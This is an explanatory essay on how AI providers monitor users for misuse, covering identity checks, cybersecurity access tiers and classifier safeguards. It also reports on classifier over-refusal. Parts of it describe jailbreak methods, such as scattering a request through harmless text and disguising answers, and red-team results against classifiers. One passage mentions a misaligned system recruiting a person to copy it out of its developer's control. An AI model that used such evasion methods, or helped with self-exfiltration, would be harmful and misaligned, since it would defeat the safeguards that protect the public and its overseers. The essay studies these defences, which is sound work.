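# Monitoring the human user of a powerful optimiser to detect misuse

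## Why watch the person who uses a powerful optimiser?

User monitoring is a safeguard against the deliberate misuse of powerful AI systems. The company that runs such a system checks who is using it, judges what their requests are for and looks for suspicious patterns over time, to try to find the few people who want the system's help in causing serious harm. Banks run similar checks on their customers, and network administrators on their colleagues. The stakes are higher with AI because anyone who instructs a very capable system can use its abilities, including people who could never have developed that much skill themselves.

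An *optimiser* is a system that searches for effective ways to reach whatever goal someone gives it. The nearest examples today are frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and the agents that use those models to carry out long tasks. The *provider* is the company that runs the optimiser and gives others access to it. The *user* is the person or organisation whose instructions the optimiser follows. Users include the provider's employees and contractors as well as its customers.

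Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, by contrast, the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. They separate the two by who has the bad intent, because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile machine. Their definition of misuse excludes harm that a developer itself orders, so it is safer to call anyone who wants the optimiser's help with serious harm a *malicious user*, whoever employs them. As a guide to what counts as serious, the severe harms in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy document of May 2026, include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

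Suppose a vaccine laboratory buys its staff access to an optimiser. A technician there logs in with a valid password, and questions about viruses are part of the job. One day the technician asks for help making a virus more dangerous, intending to release it.

### Why obedience leaves the danger in place

Much research on AI safety tries to make systems reliably do what people want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) adopts a narrow technical definition of alignment, in which an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. If the safety research succeeds completely, the technician's optimiser will have no hidden goals, deceive nobody and work carefully through its task. It will also help to make the virus more dangerous, because that is the task, and an engineer who inspects it for faults will find none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*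 (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that human misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment can make misuse easier, because a system with its own goals would be unreliable for carrying out a user's plan with many steps. They expect a system whose goals keep matching the user's as the user's change to support longer and more sophisticated schemes than one whose goals match only the user's current ones. Partial obedience may be enough, though, if the system is so powerful that one compliant act could be catastrophic.

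Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also supply the best objection to their own argument, which is that the risk of misuse depends on whom the system is aligned with. People outside the group it serves have no protection. But if it serves everyone whose interests count morally, nobody is outside, and it no longer follows from the meaning of "aligned" that the system is available for misuse. The dispute is then about how companies actually build and sell their systems. Providers attempt this broader kind of alignment by training models to be harmless as well as helpful and honest, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that none had succeeded in preventing misuse by 2025.

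The technician could misuse even an optimiser fully aligned with all of humanity. Such an optimiser ought to help a vaccine researcher who studies how viruses spread, and the technician can ask for the same help in the same words. This is a *dual-use request*, one that serves legitimate and harmful purposes equally well. Whether humanity gains from an answer depends on who is asking and what they will do with it. The optimiser cannot work that out from its own good intentions, so somebody has to find out about the user.

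### What monitoring adds to other safeguards

Authentication checks whether the person logging in is the authorised user, which the technician is. Neumann (1999) argued in *The Challenges of Insider Misuse* that good authentication removes much of the threat from outsiders but leaves most of the threat from insiders. It still helps a monitor, because people who know that investigators can trace an action to a name may hesitate to misuse the optimiser. An identity check establishes a little more than a password does, but neither shows what the person intends to do.

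Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model may well refuse if the technician asks bluntly. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, models that refuse a direct request may still comply when a user rephrases it or places it in another context, and training harder to prevent this may make models refuse ordinary medical questions. A refusal also leaves the technician with a working login and free to try again, and unless someone records it, neither the provider nor the laboratory learns of the attempt.

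Monitoring the AI's own conduct uses much the same software as monitoring its user, but it looks for misbehaviour by the AI. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system OpenAI uses to review the work of its internal coding agents after each *session* (one continuous conversation or agent task). The system checks the agents' tool use and written reasoning for behaviour that departs from the user's intent or from company rules, and passes suspicious cases to people. Checking against company rules might catch some misuse by staff, but checking against the user's intent could not, because an agent that faithfully carries out a malicious instruction is doing what its user intended.

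The two kinds of monitoring can overlap. Shah and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could recruit a malicious person to help copy it out of the developer's control, in which case a monitor would need to watch both the person and the system.

### What a monitor can see of different users

How much a provider can learn about someone depends heavily on how that person reaches the optimiser.

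| User | What the provider's monitor can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Account and payment details, prompts and responses, history across sessions | Occupation, purpose, activity on other services |
| Business customer | The organisation's identity, the volume and content of its traffic | Which person stands behind a request |
| Customer's employee | Requests sent through the employer's account, sometimes with a code for the individual | Name, job, assigned projects |
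| Contractor | Whatever the account in use reveals, whether it belongs to the contractor or a client | Which client the work is for, and whether that client approved it |
| Provider's own staff | Internal accounts, company devices, personnel records, logs of use | Actions by those with enough privilege to alter the logs |

The technician belongs in the third row, which is an awkward case because the evidence is split between two organisations. The provider can read the request, but it comes from a vaccine company that sends many virology requests, so it may not stand out. The laboratory knows that nobody assigned the technician to this work, but it may never look at the request.

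Providers have begun to narrow this gap with codes that identify individual users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, guidance for businesses that build on its models, recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to their requests. The customer makes it by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it irreversibly, so OpenAI can recognise the same person again without learning their name. The identifiers are optional, but without them OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation if suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a set threshold. Where identifiers exist, it may cut off only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. If OpenAI is highly confident that a violation occurred, it blocks the identifier completely, and according to its *Safety checks*, it currently cannot lift the block. The same page asks customers to stop blocked people from opening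 new accounts, so the block works only as well as the customer controls who gets an account.

Some customers also have *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reported that safeguards for these customers assessed each request separately, and that OpenAI was developing a way to analyse related activity together.

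Monitoring works only if users access the optimiser through a provider. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can monitor how they use it.

### From record to response

A model usually keeps nothing from a session once it ends, so the monitor needs its own records to connect a question on Monday with another on Friday. The Frontier Model Forum lists the material developers can use: the user's queries, the model's responses, the conversation so far, the user's past interactions, any data the user supplies for further training, the model's reasoning, and its internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

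Software then scores this material for the likelihood of harm. The software may be a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, or a second language model instructed to look for misuse. A probe, a very simple classifier that works on the activations, needs less compute and adds almost no delay. The scoring can serve *intent screening*, which judges from a request and its context whether its purpose is harmful, or *anomaly detection*, which picks out behaviour that is unusual for a user or group of users. The technician's request might score fairly high on harm and low on abnormality, since colleagues often ask about viruses.

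A score above a chosen threshold produces a *flag*, a signal that a request, session or account needs attention. Some flags trigger an automatic response, such as blocking the reply. Others go to a human reviewer. The Frontier Model Forum considers human reviewers better than current software at judging ambiguous cases, but they work slowly and may have to read private material. In the technician's case, a reviewer might look at earlier sessions and contact the laboratory, bringing the two halves of the evidence together for the first time.

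The response should match the severity of the case. In mild cases, the provider can alter a single answer. In more serious ones, it can end the session, restrict the account or, at worst, call the police. Under OpenAI's framework, response teams establish the cause and extent of an incident, contain it and work out whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The framework also covers incidents that no software flagged, since an employee, a user, a regulator or the press may be the first to report one.

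A monitor's *recall* is the share of actual misuse that it flags. Its *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. The *base rate* is the share of all users, or of all requests, that are malicious. If a provider lowers the threshold for flagging to catch the technician, it will raise recall but also flag more of the technician's innocent colleagues. Where the base rate is very low, those colleagues can easily account for most of the flags.

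### Early history

Abuse of valid access by trusted people was a recognised problem in computer security well before anyone sold access to AI. Neumann, of the research institute SRI, wrote a paper on insider misuse for a workshop at RAND in August 1999. It defines an insider as a user who has passed the authentication for a particular system, so the same person can be an insider in one part of an organisation's network and an outsider in another. Commercial detection tools of the time looked mainly for known attacks by outsiders. Neumann wanted organisations to prevent what insider misuse they could through finer control over access, and to detect the rest using rules for known kinds of misuse and statistical profiles that would reveal departures from a user's normal behaviour.

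The paper acknowledges several difficulties. An experienced insider can avoid statistical detection by staying close to normal behaviour. Rules have to suit the workplace, and someone has to define misuse first: "what does unauthorized use mean when everything is authorized?" Neumann also considered adding psychological traits to the profiles but doubted that it would work. The paper also argued that in some cases an organisation should let the misuse continue under close observation to gather evidence. This approach suits optimisers badly, because a provider that did this with the technician might be supplying the help it was investigating.

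Early work on superintelligent AI gives a reason to supervise its users, but the concern is more that they are gullible than that they are malicious. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied ways to control an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper treats the people who question the system largely as a weak point, because an AI much cleverer than they are might talk them into releasing it.

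*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020), from a group at the University of Cambridge, was an early full proposal to watch AI customers for misuse. It covered cloud companies that rented out ready-made models for tasks such as translation and face recognition. Customers could sign up in a few clicks, so the companies had little idea what their customers were doing. But the companies already counted requests for billing, and the group thought monitoring could start from those records. They suggested indicators of misuse, such as a high rate of requests involving many different faces, which might mean surveillance of a population, or repeated searches for one face, which might mean that somebody was tracking an individual. To detect misuse that nobody had foreseen, a company could compare each customer's activity with that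 customer's past activity and with the activity of other customers.

This concept had not been tested in an experiment, and its typical suspect was an organisation with a harmful project rather than a lone employee of a reputable organisation. Javadi and colleagues said that an indicator justifies a closer look but proves nothing. They also found that European law discouraged monitoring. A company would probably need people's explicit consent to process their sensitive personal data, but it could hardly identify those people without processing the data first. A company that looked for illegal activity might also lose the legal protection available to passive hosts, which gave it a reason to "play dumb". Five years later, the Frontier Model Forum listed automated misuse detection, backed by human review, among its industry's common practices.

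## What does an identity check establish?

In 2020, when Javadi and colleagues proposed monitoring the customers of AI services, those customers could sign up in a few clicks. Regulators require banks to vet new customers more carefully, through *know-your-customer checks* (KYC). AI providers have begun to copy parts of the procedure, mainly for users who want help with dangerous but legitimate work.

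### How banks know their customers

*KYChain* (2020), a paper on how banks could share customer records, describes a bank's duties from the time a client joins. The bank verifies the client's identity, judges how trustworthy the client is, keeps its records up to date and checks transactions for suspicious activity. A security researcher's blog post, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, gives the industry's names for the main parts. *Customer identification* attaches a real identity to an account before the bank opens it. *Customer due diligence* establishes what normal activity looks like for that customer. *Enhanced due diligence* means deeper review and closer monitoring of riskier customers.

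A bank that takes on a small café expects daily takings of a certain size, so it can notice a large transfer from abroad, ask about it, and escalate the matter if the answer is unconvincing. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) describes how banks also report suspicious activity to regulators and share information about suspicious customers with each other through authorised channels. It explains that banks need to monitor accounts to catch gradual misuse, and need to know who owns the accounts to attribute what they find to anyone.

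AI providers have copied these parts unevenly. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies the controls that providers can apply to deployed models, describes the identity control as an authenticated account with traceable requests, "not full regulatory KYC". Providers assess a customer's risk mainly in special programmes for cybersecurity professionals. Scrutiny continues wherever the provider keeps records, although OpenAI by default keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days. Reporting has the weakest counterpart, because a bank must report its suspicions, whereas in the arrangement that *Beyond Training* describes, regulators or auditors can consult a provider's logs under documented procedures.

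People who want to extend KYC to AI tend to take its record in banking for granted. Feldman and colleagues call it a proven model, but their evidence is that payment systems still handle very large volumes despite the checks. That is a good reason to think honest customers can live with KYC, but it is little evidence of how many criminals the checks stop. They give no figure for that, and a reliable one would be hard to produce because undetected money laundering can't be counted.

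The synthetic DNA trade is a less encouraging comparison. Some manufacturers screen orders and verify customers, and US guidance from 2024 covers both. But IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes how the think tank's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to their coworking office, with no questions from the seller. It proposes a target of 90% of providers correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests, which suggests that the industry is some way short of that.

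### From computing power to models

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), an early plan to bring KYC to AI, proposed that the US government make companies that rent out computing power identify any customer whose use passed a threshold. To measure use, the companies could convert the chip-hours they already count for billing into a total number of computing operations, without inspecting what a customer was computing. They would also keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers who used their most advanced chips, and Chinese organisations could use the cloud to access chips that export controls stopped them from buying.

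Egan and Heim wrote about people who train powerful models and left the use of finished models out of scope, so their scheme would have missed the vaccine technician, who does not train models. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described KYC for computing providers as a proposal.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) outlined how a developer could vet organisations that defend computer systems before giving them access to its models. The developer would examine an applicant's legal status and security practices and run background checks on named staff. For the riskiest models, it might allow access only from secured terminals inside controlled buildings. In February 2026, OpenAI opened a programme for vetted defenders, but it did not require such terminals.

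### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude models for identity documents in April 2026. A spokesperson said the check applied to a small number of cases in which activity suggested fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. A new privacy policy followed on 8 July. It let people whose accounts Anthropic had flagged, but not banned, use identity documents in an appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A bank identifies customers before it opens their accounts, whereas Anthropic makes these checks afterwards, and many Claude users may never face one.

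Anthropic checks users' identities through Persona, a verification company. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* currently requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card that is in date and undamaged. The user may also have to take a live selfie with a phone. Persona compares the face with the photograph on the document and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. If the check succeeds, Anthropic learns that the document looks genuine and that the person holding the phone resembles its photograph. For an organisation, it also learns that an identifiable person has claimed to act for a registered body.

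Cybersecurity workers need more than this, because Claude's safeguards block some requests that both attackers and defenders make. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens those safeguards for approved users, with three levels since October 2026. OpenAI's equivalent began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now has two levels under the name Daybreak.

| Level | Who can apply | What the applicant must provide | Work it is meant for |
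|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, account of the work, basic security controls for organisations | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of an established testing team or firm, assurance that it runs background checks | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) |
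| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Proof of authority to test critical systems, in-depth review with the US government | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and hardware key for individuals, separate review for organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models |
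| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare individual exceptions | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls | Authorised test attacks and exploit development, with specialised models |

The evidence Anthropic requires for its Red Team level resembles enhanced due diligence. An established testing firm can qualify to apply with a single proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a test report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require sign-in methods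 that resist phishing (tricking someone into giving away their login) and exclude long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model.

Anthropic also continues to look for misuse after approving participants. It normally requires them to let it retain their data for this purpose, though organisations with an exemption can take part under zero data retention. It restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated flags.

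OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained the company's own programme with a dual-use request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing software or from someone planning to break into it. Two months later, OpenAI named the first organisations to join, including large banks and security companies, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). It introduced the Blue and Red levels in August, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

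An individual who wants Blue access today must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI sets out the remaining steps:

1. The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and the sign-in codes that arrive by email or text message.
2. They register at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a compatible hardware key, a small device that proves its holder is present.
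3. They store recovery keys, because they may lose the account permanently without them, and sign in again.
4. They complete the identity check.
5. They choose the hardware key to use for Daybreak and wait for a decision. Completing every step does not guarantee approval.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported in July that the identity check also uses Persona and combines a government document with other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. According to the article, the check connects a real person to the account once, while the key protects the account at later logins.

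OpenAI introduced its physical key requirement in stages. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) set a deadline of 1 June for individuals with the most permissive access to adopt stronger sign-in, for which software passkeys were enough. OpenAI later announced that all individual members would need a physical key from 1 September, and its current rules give existing members until 1 October. Organisations follow a separate route. In April, OpenAI allowed them to attest that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing.

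### Letting institutions vouch for scientists

Feldman and colleagues designed their scheme for biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins. Software can compare a sequence with known pathogens, but it cannot reliably predict whether a truly new one would be dangerous. They therefore want the company hosting a tool to ask whether it can trust the user.

A researcher would apply for access through an employer, not directly to the host. The employer would confirm the person's identity and role, vouch for the project and check government exclusion lists, such as those of sanctioned people and terrorist organisations. The host would decide which institutions to trust, and could be stricter for riskier tools. For example, it might open a small protein model to many institutions but limit a model that designs whole genomes to those with a strong record of oversight.

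Once the researcher has access, software screens the sequences that the tool produces. If a sequence resembles a pathogen's and the declared project does not explain why, the host can freeze the sequence and start an inquiry. The host also compares each user's activity over time with the declared purpose. Several weak signals together can trigger a review, but a person must make the decision to suspend anyone. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble can lose access for all its staff.

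An independent researcher would need a sponsor, such as a university, which could submit the request, vet the person and the project, and take responsibility for oversight. Feldman and colleagues suggest that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. That inference seems weak, because a university has reason to refuse an honest stranger if it would gain nothing from the project and could lose its own access over it. They argue more convincingly that few people outside institutions need tools capable of designing a pandemic agent, because a design has little practical effect without laboratory work. The same argument would be hard to make about cybersecurity, where independent researchers can find serious flaws without a laboratory, and Anthropic and OpenAI both admit individuals at their lowest level.

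The vaccine technician would have an easier time than the independent researcher. The laboratory would vouch for the technician in good faith. Screening might flag a sequence that resembles a virus, but Feldman and colleagues use almost this case to show how a review should clear an innocent person. In their example, an influenza vaccine researcher's sequences resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer lets the work continue because the declared project explains them. The same sequences would lead to a closer review if the person had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes. Comparing use with a declared purpose therefore works best against people with a poor cover story, and the technician's job provides an excellent one.

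Long-term monitoring might still catch the technician, especially if a reviewer contacted the laboratory, but Feldman and colleagues leave such details to whoever runs the scheme. They concede that slow, careful misuse is hard to detect and that no access control system fully solves the problem of insiders.

Like other monitoring, the scheme fails once a tool is open source, so developers need a reason to keep their tools on controlled servers. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests that research funders could offer free or cheap computing to developers who host their models and manage access to them properly.

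### What a verified identity adds

The most measurable benefit of an identity check is that a provider can permit legitimate work it would otherwise block. OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as bypassing authentication or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them without Blue access and 2.0% with it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only with Red access, completed 95.0%.

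Those numbers understate what Blue members gain, because the test measures offensive techniques and Blue is for defence. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but the model's own training still makes it refuse the most dangerous requests. An individual who passes the identity check still gets access to very little of the riskiest work. OpenAI reserves that work for organisations, and proof of identity alone gives less access as the models become more capable. With its newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red members get fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, requires another approval on top of Red, along with the additional identity and account security requirements reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

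Verified identity also helps a provider connect accounts. Someone who spreads a harmful project over several accounts may look harmless in each one, but the provider can detect the pattern if the same document was used to verify them all. Limiting how often a document can be used also helps counter this. When OpenAI introduced organisation verification on its developer platform, it allowed each identity document to verify only one organisation every 90 days.

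Bans become harder to escape for the same reason. A banned user can get a new email address in minutes, but a new passport is much harder to get. The ban still applies only to one provider's service, so Feldman and colleagues propose a shared register that would let other hosts refuse people whom one host had banned for misuse. An innocent person listed by mistake could then be refused by those hosts too.

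The deterrent effect of a traceable name is harder to measure. Feldman and colleagues expect it to work best on people acting alone. It presumably works less well on anyone who expects a government's protection or does not expect to survive the attack.

### Who the checks shut out

Many innocent people cannot pass an identity check. Anthropic does not accept digital driving licences, student cards, employee badges or temporary paper documents, so someone who has lost a passport may have to wait for the replacement. In June 2026 Anthropic let people take the selfie with a computer's webcam, but its current instructions mention only a phone. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. It also requires individuals to own a hardware key, and it may not support a key even if the key is sold as meeting the right standard.

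People without an organisation can lose some access even when their identity documents are valid. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI had emailed individual Blue members to say they would lose API access to Blue from 20 November. They could still use it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but would need a business account to build it into their own software. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

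Passing the check may not be enough to keep an account either. In October 2026 The Insider's Russian-language article *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* described Claude users who lost their accounts after verifying themselves with Russian passports. Anthropic does not officially offer Claude in Russia, but one of these users lived in New Zealand, where it does. Nobody has established that nationality was the reason, and UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentioned other people who had passed the check with Russian driving licences.

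The two companies offer different remedies. Anthropic lets people retry with a better photograph or another document, then contact its staff, and it has a separate appeal form for bans. Applicants it rejects for the cybersecurity programme can keep using its generally available models and reapply after seven days. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt, but its support staff cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. This caused trouble when OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access because of its own technical error and told them to reapply. In a forum post titled *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user said they had been approved for more than a month, lost that approval through this error and then failed the new check. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier result.

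A provider can limit the harm by checking identity only where the danger justifies it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes anonymous use of deliberately limited systems, registration for more capable ones, and access to frontier systems only for vetted organisations. Someone without identity documents could still study with AI, but independent experts would have no access to the strongest systems, however good their reasons for wanting it.

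### Who can still get through

Even a strict check has trouble with false, borrowed and stolen identities. Live selfies and physical documents make a crude forgery harder to use, but a well-funded group can set up a real company with a false purpose. Anthropic requires a registration at least a year old, which would force a small front company to plan ahead. Feldman and colleagues admit that a state could create a front institution, but note that banks have ways of detecting customers who hide behind complicated ownership.

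It is simpler to borrow an account from someone with genuine documents who has already passed the check. Hardware keys give little protection against this, because the owner can hand over the key or sign in on the borrower's behalf. OpenAI forbids members to share or sell access, and Anthropic allows only the team named in the application to use its two higher levels. The companies can remove members who break these rules, but somebody has to notice the sharing first.

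Hardware keys are much more useful against theft. The secret that unlocks the account stays on the key, so a thief cannot obtain it through a fake login page or copy it from a stolen password file. The keys do less against an intruder who already controls the owner's computer. In that case, the provider has to detect the intruder by noticing a change in how the account is used.

All these weaknesses concern whether the provider has the right person. The technician presents a harder problem, because everything the check confirms would be true. The passport is genuine, the face matches, the laboratory is reputable and the job involves viruses. Certificates, references and background checks would tell the provider more about the technician's past, but they would not reveal a plan the technician had told nobody about. Anthropic allows for malicious users even at its highest level of access, where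 it prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, but the technician could simply leave the intent unstated.

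## Can intent be read from a single request?

A user can hide a plan by never mentioning it, so the provider has to infer it from the request. Software does most of this screening because a large provider receives far more requests than its staff could read. Classifiers have become good at recognising dangerous subjects, but a dangerous purpose is harder to recognise because people with opposite purposes may type the same words.

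### From a written policy to a score

A screening classifier is often a language model that developers have retrained to rate text for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explained how Anthropic trains one from a written policy, called a constitution, that lists the kinds of content to allow or block. The constitution for chemical weapons listed explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden.

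The researchers then generated requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, using a language model that had not been trained to refuse. They translated and paraphrased these examples and added *jailbreaks*, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. They also mixed in ordinary harmless text to teach the classifier what not to flag. If a new danger appears, developers can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

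The finished system had an input classifier, which rated the user's request, and an output classifier, which rated the answer while the model was writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold.

Screening the request can stop a dangerous answer before it starts. But an innocent-looking request can lead to a dangerous answer, and only a check on the answer will find it. That check may come too late, because the provider cannot take back text the user has already seen. During Anthropic's tests, a software error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged harmful content. One tester appeared to have defeated the whole system until the researchers found the error.

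Each classifier needs its own threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. A provider can also flag a high-scoring request without blocking it. In an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic combined real-time classifiers that blocked answers with more powerful ones that searched for jailbreaks offline.

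### How well the classifiers work

Anthropic first tested a very cautious version by inviting 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product.

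The researchers used automated attacks to test an improved version aimed only at chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of jailbreaks of kinds absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, although the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

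*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) dealt with two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the request. Attacks like these can make the model much less useful to the attacker. The researchers tested two that scattered the request and disguised the answer, though neither disguise depended on the request. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. The difference suggested that attackers might find other attacks that reduced accuracy less.

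The new design replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which rates the answer together with the request that produced it. This made disguises harder to use but increased the computation required by half. To reduce it, the researchers added a first classifier that needs little computation, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The first classifier never refuses anything itself, so its false alarms waste some computation but do not block innocent users.

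In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the model's internal activations. Training it to judge unfinished answers took some care, because two answers can share the same harmless opening when only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers avoided this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe rated most harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not trigger it.

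The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the text classifier work better together than alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the older design with the three newer ones. A "serious weakness" here is an attack that drew useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

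| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

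Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four. With counts this small, chance could explain some of the improvement. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The reduction in computing is much more impressive, and it makes screening every exchange practical.

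Both papers measure how well software recognises forbidden content. The people attacking the classifiers had Anthropic's permission and were trying to help it, but blocking them rightly counted as a success. The constitution forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, whoever asks, so a classifier trained on it can be very accurate without detecting anyone's intent.

### The safeguards on current models

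In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, a model whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. If one triggers, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct interventions, so the share of sessions wrongly disrupted must be lower. It also reported that an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, using 30 public jailbreaks, and that the model complied with none.

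Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. "Prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" covers work that security testers do every day but that could cause great harm if done by attackers, such as developing exploits. "Low-risk dual use", such as scanning public systems, tends to be defensive, and "benign" use includes debugging and fixing known flaws. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two groups, and they also block much of the third.

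Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably innocent. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin and says that Fable 5's was much larger than that of any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" brought a reply from a weaker model. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) quotes security researchers with similar complaints. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it had some connection with cybersecurity, and Matt Suiche thought that it seemed to be reacting to keywords.

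Anthropic has since moved the boundary in both directions. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks their method in over 99% of cases but flags more routine coding. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic made its biology classifier more precise by rewriting the constitution to describe innocent uses in more detail and then retraining the classifier, which reduced biology interventions by about 85%. The model became much more useful for health questions and education, but requests about virology still went to a weaker model, so the technician and every innocent colleague would get the weaker model.

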